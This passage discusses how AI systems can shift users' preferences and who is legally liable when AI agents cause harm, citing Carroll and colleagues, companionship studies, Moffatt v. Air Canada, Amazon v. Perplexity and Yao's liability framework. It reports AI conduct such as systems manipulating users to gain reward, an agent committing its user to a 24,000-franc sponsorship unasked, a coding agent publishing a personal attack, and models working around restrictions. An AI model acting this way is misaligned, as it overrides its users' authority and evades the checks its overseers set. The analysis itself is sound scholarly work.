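Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob values each step without them at 10 and each step with them at −100. The first one he sees turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values a step with them at 100 and a step without them at −100. The table gives the totals over three steps.

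| Whose preferences count | Never show them | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob's at each step | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems come closest to the second row, because they count each click as it happens. The usual way of training chatbots is closer to the third row, because people rate an answer after reading it and may rate it higher if it flatters or misleads them. In both rows the system does best by converting Bob, although he would have objected beforehand.

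Counting only Bob's preferences at the start prevents this, but it causes other problems. If he were already a conspiracy theorist, the system would work to keep him one. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

Making the system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help. Over two steps, converting Bob isn't worthwhile, because the total is 0 instead of 20. But clickbait brings an immediate gain, and only a system that looks further ahead accounts for the resulting loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either permits influence that seems wrong or rules out too much. The most cautious standard allows an action only if every version of the person prefers the result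 to having no system, which in Bob's case leaves only doing nothing.

The mathematics can't determine which version of a person should count. Carroll and colleagues give exactly the same numbers to Bob and to Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but is glad of the nudges once she has started. Many people would side with Diana's later self but Bob's earlier one. The model also counts beliefs and moods as part of a state of mind, so someone's reward function can change without their preferences changing. Bob, for example, might have wanted the truth throughout and been misled about where to find it.

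### Experiments on changing preferences

The same difficulty arises in experiments with people. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI chatbot or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

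Random assignment makes this good evidence that the conversation affected the later choice. But based on the group sizes, about 68% of the first group and 62% of the second had initially chosen AI, so most of the gap came from people who moved towards humans after talking to one. People's beliefs also changed. Those who talked to the AI found it more supportive than they had expected, and those who talked to a human found the human less judgemental. Someone who had always wanted a kind listener could therefore change their choice because they learned where to find one, even though their preference stayed the same.

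Shi and colleagues also report a 28-day trial with 981 people. Among those who discussed personal topics with ChatGPT every day, the share who would choose AI for personal matters rose from 31.6% to 43.2%. It stayed flat among those who discussed impersonal topics. The shift therefore lasts longer than a few minutes and depends on what people talk about, but learning could explain this too.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model to be more or less eager for a relationship with its user, and 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the eager versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points. Yet attachment to the eager versions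 grew, as did people's intention to seek AI companionship. This is harder to explain as learning, because if people had simply discovered that they liked these versions, their ratings should have risen along with their attachment. However, much of the increase in sadness at parting came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

A behaviourist would conclude from this result that people who keep going back to a companion prefer having it, whereas someone who thinks of a preference as a judgement would give more weight to the falling ratings. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term approval developers use in training overstates how much people will like such behaviour later.

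Older research on social media also suggests that platforms can change people's views. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites a randomised study in which losing access to Facebook before the 2018 US election made people less politically polarised. The study doesn't separate the effect of Facebook's recommendations from the effects of friends' posts or of reading less news.

Some preferences seem much steadier. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 people reread what they had written roughly 22 months earlier on how an AI model should behave, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. Reading their own words first may have encouraged them to agree. People could also keep the same general view of how AI should behave while coming to rely on it for different things.

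### Preferences that arise in interaction

All these studies treat a preference as something a person has, which advice may then alter. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) question that assumption in *The Intercepted Self*. They propose a relational account, in which the self is a process that develops through dealings with other people, institutions, language and tools, and preferences arise in those dealings. They say this account explains what makes individuality possible rather than denying it. It concerns where a person's preferences come from, unlike the theory of the extended mind, which concerns how far a person's mind reaches.

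On this account, AI assistants matter because they can act before their users do. Schiller and colleagues point out that an AI assistant works only within its user's standpoint, unlike a human assistant, who has their own. If the AI suggests a restaurant and the user accepts, that choice can become one of the habits the AI uses to predict what the user expects next.

The account fits a seller who had no minimum price in mind until her program suggested $19,000, because she had no earlier minimum for the program to follow or distort. It fits less well if she needs $19,500 to pay off a loan and would have refused $19,000 from anyone. An experimenter could find out how common each case is by giving sellers a suggested minimum and telling them that a computer drew it at random. Sellers could learn nothing about the market from the number, so if it still affected the lowest price they accepted,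 their preferences would have formed partly in response to it.

Even if every preference has such a history, people can have preferences before they receive a particular piece of advice. Shi and colleagues' participants, for example, chose a partner before the conversation began. Researchers can therefore still measure a change under the relational account, but the account weakens the assumption that the earlier preference is the person's own and that the program produced the later one.

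### Putting the advice inside the utility function

A defender of the two-player model can reply that the doctor's preferences never changed. The doctor always disliked going against advice, and the recommendation only created an opportunity to do so. The doctor's utility function would then depend on the advice as well as the treatment and the patient's health. McLaughlin and Spiess's model already has this form. It uses one fixed formula for the doctor's losses under every kind of advice, and it treats the designer and the doctor as separate parties.

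The model still makes testable predictions when the doctor's utility function includes a fixed penalty for refusing advice. An economist who has estimated this penalty at 0.3 can predict that the doctor will accept advice to treat a patient whose risk is 36% and refuse it at 34%. That prediction could turn out to be wrong. The model would no longer be testable, though, if the economist added a new term to the utility function after every failed prediction.

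The same approach can handle slower changes. Carroll and colleagues prove that a single fixed reward function can represent any chosen standard for judging everything that happens, provided that the description of each situation includes its whole history. But this works equally well for every row of Bob's table, so it gives no reason to choose one row over another.

With this repair, there is no longer a fixed standard for judging whether the program served the person. Suppose a program shares the preferences Bob holds after his conversion. By Sourbut and colleagues' measure, applied to a single step, its alignment with Bob is 0 before it shows him anything and 1 afterwards, because it has changed his preferences to match its own.

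This matters less for the doctor, because the patient's health is a standard that the advice doesn't change. By that standard, the recommendation raised the expected loss from 0.4 to 0.6. McLaughlin and Spiess note that a designer could also count the doctor's loss from refusing the recommendation. Treating would then be the right choice after the advice, with an expected loss of 0.6 compared with 0.7 for not treating, but the doctor would still have been better off without the advice. When advice is meant to serve the person receiving it, as with Bob or the users of AI companions, there may be no such outside standard.

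People also have preferences about how their preferences change, and a defender could use these as the standard. Diana might ask her trainer in advance to ignore her complaints, and Bob might ask his system never to try to convert him. Honouring both requests would give the result most people want. But Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. A utility function that includes her health worries and her hunger might predict both requests, but it wouldn't determine which one the assistant should follow.

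## Who answers for harm done by a person and an AI agent together

A court hearing a claim for damages has to decide which person or company, if any, owes the money, whereas an economist who can't tell whether a program served its user can leave the question open. To decide, the court usually has to treat the program as somebody's tool, somebody's representative or a party in its own right. Legislators make the same choice for many cases at once.

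### A chatbot's advice on bereavement fares

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after a grandmother's death. According to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*, a chatbot on the airline's website suggested that passengers could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. Employees later told Moffatt that the airline didn't allow this, and Moffatt claimed the $880 difference. Business Law Today reports that the airline admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" but argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

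Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided the case in February 2024, understood the airline to be claiming that the chatbot was legally separate and responsible for its own actions. According to Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot and had lost money as a result.

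Air Canada's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot were a separate agent. Check-in staff are separate agents too, and an airline normally has to answer for what they tell passengers. To escape liability, Air Canada also had to show that the chatbot alone was responsible, which would have left Moffatt with nothing because a chatbot has no money. The tribunal could therefore rule against the airline without deciding whether the chatbot had goals of its own, and it apparently heard no evidence about how the chatbot worked.

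### Who is shopping on Amazon?

Deciding who is acting is harder when a user sends a program onto another company's website. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled on Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet's optional Assistant can shop for the user. It takes screenshots of the pages in the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of its store. Perplexity did not comply and chose not to have the Assistant identify itself, and Amazon sued in November 2025.

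Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. Amazon's customers had let the Assistant use their accounts, but Amazon had not authorized Perplexity to access its computers. The appeal therefore depended on who was accessing them.

Amazon argued that Perplexity was responsible, because the Assistant chose its own steps under the direction of Perplexity's servers. It also cited Perplexity's description of a program that "behaves like an efficient human shopper". Perplexity replied that the Assistant was "mere computer software" with no intent beyond what the user directed, like a browser that fills in a delivery address. But in a public post quoted by Customer Experience Dive, Perplexity had accused Amazon of not believing in people's right "to have an assistant or an employee" act for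 them. Both descriptions put the user in charge, but an employee, unlike software, is a person, and the word "whoever" covers persons.

A district court sided with Amazon in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to stop until the case was decided. In August the Ninth Circuit cancelled that order. The judges reasoned that the Assistant couldn't itself be entering Amazon's computers because it was "a tool, not a person". Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so on the evidence before the court, the user was entering Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity was not.

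Under Amazon's reading of the law, Perplexity's customers might be guilty of helping it break in. The judges also doubted that Congress wanted to expose shoppers to prosecution, and added that courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour.

The ruling covers only "access" under the federal law and a similar California one. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims (civil claims for compensation). So a court could treat the program as the user's tool under anti-hacking law and still hold its maker liable for a loss it causes.

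Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court refused on September 10, leaving the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). That could matter because the judges had limited their ruling to the evidence they had. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, an assistant made by Meta.

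Both moves rely on contract law. People who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that unauthorized AI agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed". This fits the court's description of the user as the one who enters. If shoppers are using a tool, Amazon can hold them to its rules about tools, which the judges noted it was still free to set. So the description that protected Perplexity under one law could put its users in breach of contract.

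### Autonomy as an excuse

Yao (2026) explains in *Acting with AI* that under California's AB 316, approved in October 2025, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defeat a claim simply by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be making this kind of argument.

Under the law, a company can still argue that it took proper care or that somebody else caused the harm. Courts must also still decide between the people who built a system and the people who used it. Suppose the program selling the Camry falsely tells a buyer that the car has never been in an accident. Neither the seller nor the software company can use the excuse that the program chose its own words, but a court still has to decide which of them compensates the buyer.

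AB 316 is also compatible with the view that programs are agents. A company may say that its program made a choice, but it can't escape liability on that ground alone.

Congress could go further by adopting a proposal from Senators Hawley and Murphy to extend federal anti-hacking law to developers and operators whose AI agents recklessly cause damage (Vogel, 2026, *EqualAI CEO*). The company's recklessness could then matter more than whether the user or the company accessed the computer.

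### Banks and their customers' programs

Companies can also assign losses by contract before any court hears a case. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) summarises a TechCrunch report from November 2026 on new terms at several US banks. Citi, PNC and Citizens now hold customers responsible for what outside AI agents do with their accounts, and JPMorgan and Bank of America had announced similar policies in October. The banks say they won't reverse transactions started by automated assistants, even mistaken ones. At Citi, customers are responsible even for what hackers do after breaking into the agent. The underlying law is unsettled, so it isn't clear how far courts would enforce such terms.

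These terms resemble the instrument view because the customer answers for the program, but they go further by making Citi's customers bear the loss even when someone hijacks their AI agent. People whose cars are stolen don't normally have to pay for the thief's crash. Citi also exempts its own AI agents from the added liability, so the loss from the same mistaken transfer could fall on different parties depending on who supplied the program.

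Citi probably exempts its own agents because it can test and limit its own software but can't inspect everyone else's. The exemption also gives customers a reason to prefer Citi's agents. No theory of what an agent is would distinguish Citi's agents from other companies' agents.

A customer who bears a loss under these terms may still have a claim against the company that supplied the program, but many losses are too small to be worth a lawsuit. Vogel describes an investor who asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, and he had to pay a $200 cancellation fee he had never approved. For losses this small, the contract terms may in practice decide who pays.

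### Matching harm to existing law

Yao argues that courts can divide responsibility by looking at how a person and a program planned the harmful step. Yao borrows Bratman's conditions for joint action but doesn't assume that programs meet them. Programs behave enough like partners that people trust them and check them less. Harm can follow when the program departs from the plan the user thinks the two share.

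Yao then matches each kind of interaction to rules that courts already apply to people.

| Interaction | Who plans what | Existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | The person controls each step | Liability for defective products and missing warnings |
| Joint planning, with the program following | The person sets the goal and the program chooses the means | The control test for independent contractors |
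| Joint planning, with the person following | The program recommends and the person carries it out | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation |
| Drift | The program pursues an aim the person never endorsed | "Frolic and detour", then strict product liability |

Under the control test, an employer who directs how a job is done is liable for harm the worker causes while doing it. A client who asks a contractor only for a result generally isn't liable. If a user sets a goal and the program chooses how to reach it, the user is more like the contractor's client.

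When the person follows the program's advice, liability depends on how the program presented it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. On Yao's account, the developer may be liable if a program presents invented cases as real without any sign of doubt. If the program labels them as unverified and the lawyers don't check, the lawyers are mainly at fault. Moffatt's case is also of this kind, because Moffatt acted on the chatbot's advice and the claim was for negligent misrepresentation.

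The rule on frolic and detour concerns employees who stray from their work. A delivery driver who goes a few streets out of the way for lunch is on a detour, and the employer is still liable for a crash. If the driver leaves for a day at the beach, that is a frolic, and the employer is not liable. Yao applies this rule to a companion chatbot that gradually starts encouraging a vulnerable user to self-harm, without any request from the user. The user is not responsible for that change, and the developer is liable for a design that allowed it.

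The main evidence is the interaction log, a timestamped record of instructions, messages, approvals and the tools the program used. Yao would have courts use it to ask four things about the harmful step:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the step?
3. Was the step within the program's stated abilities and permissions?
4. Was it a high-risk step, such as an irreversible one or one that affects other people, taken without confirmation?

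An AI agent's step counts as joint planning if it served the person's goal by a means the person hadn't authorised. It counts as drift if nothing links it to that goal, or if the agent was pursuing a new aim. A high-risk step creates a duty to ask first, but the risk alone doesn't decide whether the step was joint planning or drift.

One incident can fall into several categories. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had let it find bugs, respond to other programmers and write a blog. Yao treats the operator's assignment of these tasks as joint planning, and the writing of the attack as a shift towards drift. Why the agent could publish the attack without anyone's approval is a separate question.

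### The Davos sponsorship

Yao's main example of joint planning comes from a New York Times report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected to the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

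Heyneman wanted to get into Davos, and a sponsorship is a plausible way to do it, so the agent hadn't drifted from his goal. But he hadn't asked for a sponsorship, and a five-figure promise to a third party is the sort of step that needs confirmation, so who pays would depend partly on the log.

| What the log shows | Who would probably bear the loss |
|---|---|
| The program could promise money without a spending limit or an approval step | The developer, or the company that provided the program |
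| Heyneman had knowingly given it general authority to sign contracts or make payments | Partly Heyneman |
| The program described the sponsorship and its price, and he approved it | Heyneman |
| Key records are missing, and the developer controlled the logging | The developer, unless it can show that it wasn't at fault |

A court would also have to decide how much he had lost. The reported facts don't include any payment of the 24,000 francs, and he might have had to pay something to attend anyway. If the whole €4,000 counted as a loss and the court put 75% of the fault on the developer, the developer would owe him €3,000.

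The contractor analogy explains why Heyneman might not be liable better than it explains why the developer would be. When a human contractor causes harm, the contractor pays. A program can't, so Yao compares the developer to someone who gave a contractor dangerous tools without limits on their use. That comparison doesn't follow from the control test. The same thing happens with drift. An employee on a frolic would pay personally, but when a program drifts, its developer pays as the maker of a defective product. In both cases, the program resembles a separate worker when deciding whether to release the user, but a product when deciding who should pay instead.

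The control test also deals with harm to others, but the organisers' claim to the sponsorship money would be a matter of contract, so they would have to show that Heyneman authorised the deal or had given them good reason to believe he had.

Another weakness is that the developer often controls the log that could prove it liable. Yao answers that courts can treat missing or selective records as evidence of a bad design. That helps only if someone notices the harm in time. Vogel cites a security firm's list of 59 incidents involving AI agents since July 2025, in which the median incident took 70 days to discover. Yao also acknowledges that people may get used to confirmation requests and approve them without reading them.

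### What the rival framings imply

If the program is a separate agent, it resembles an assistant who made a promise in Heyneman's name. An assistant who exceeds their authority may have to repay the employer, but a program has no money, so Heyneman would have to seek repayment from the company that supplied it.

Under this framing, it also matters whom else the program may serve. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for developers, advertisers and others whose interests a program may serve without its user's knowledge. If the supplier had earned a commission on sponsorships, there would be a strong case for making it pay, even if Heyneman had set no spending limit.

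On the instrument view, the program bears no responsibility for choosing the sponsorship. A court would ask whether Heyneman used the program carelessly and whether its makers built, tested and described it properly. If everyone took reasonable care, the sponsorship was an accident, like a bite from a well-trained police dog. Nobody would be to blame, and Heyneman would bear the loss unless the law made the developer pay regardless of fault or an insurer covered it.

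If Heyneman and the program acted jointly, he answers for the plan they shared. That plan included getting into Davos but not the sponsorship, so the developer or provider would have to answer for the sponsorship. Yao reaches a similar result without claiming that the two really acted together. A court that made that claim would have to show that the program had the right kind of intention, and the claim would not let it award Heyneman any more money.

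The developer can be held liable under all three framings, and the program doesn't pay under any of them. The framings differ more in what each side would have to prove. The parties would argue about authority and hidden interests under the separate-agent framing, about care and defects under the instrument view, and about the limits of the common plan under the joint-action view.

### Settling liability by incentives

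Since the program never pays for the harm, one can argue that courts and legislators don't need to decide what kind of thing it is. They can charge the cost to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program makes an unauthorised promise costing $30,000 once in every 10,000 tasks, an average of $3 a task. An approval step would cost the developer 50 cents a task and prevent 90% of these losses. A user could prevent all of them by watching the program, but that would take $5 worth of time per task.

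| Who bears the losses | What happens | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Watching costs more than it saves, so the user doesn't watch | $3.00 |
| The developer | The developer adds the approval step | $0.50 + $0.30 = $0.80 |

If users could see the risk before choosing a program, competition might lead developers to add a safety step even if they weren't liable for harm. Many users can't see it, so there is a good case for making the developer pay. This reasoning doesn't depend on whether the program has preferences or intentions. The law already treats companies as persons for many purposes without settling whether a company has a mind.

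The 90% depends on the program's goal. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, its models usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. If a program worked around the approval step, so that the step prevented only 10% of the losses, the step would save 30 cents and cost 50. The developer would need to change the program's goal instead. The incentive argument still holds, because a developer that bears the losses has a reason to find out which remedy works, without the judge having to know.

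The objection is stronger when both sides can prevent harm. In the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people cheated far more when they could set a dial to "maximize profit" and leave the method to the program. Users would have little reason to avoid such instructions if developers always paid for a program's dishonesty, and developers would have little reason to make the program refuse if users always paid. A court that wants both to take care has to ask what the user chose and what the design added, which reopens the dispute over whose action it was. Yao similarly argues that insurance can settle who pays but may encourage carelessness unless the cost depends on who was responsible.

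Holding liable whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply can also put the blame on someone who did nothing wrong. Moffatt might have avoided the loss by spending a minute on the airline's page about bereavement travel, which would have cost less than improving a chatbot. The tribunal instead asked whether it was reasonable to rely on information from the airline's own website. A defender of the incentive approach can answer that one correction by the airline would protect every later passenger, so the airline had the cheapest remedy. But if a correction had cost more than it saved, many people would still think the airline owed Moffatt the money because it gave the wrong answer.

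Legislators have more freedom here than judges. They can make developers pay for a class of losses without deciding what a program is, and they can change the rule if it works badly. The Ninth Circuit's judges weighed consequences, but they were applying a law about "whoever" enters a computer, so they still had to decide who had entered.
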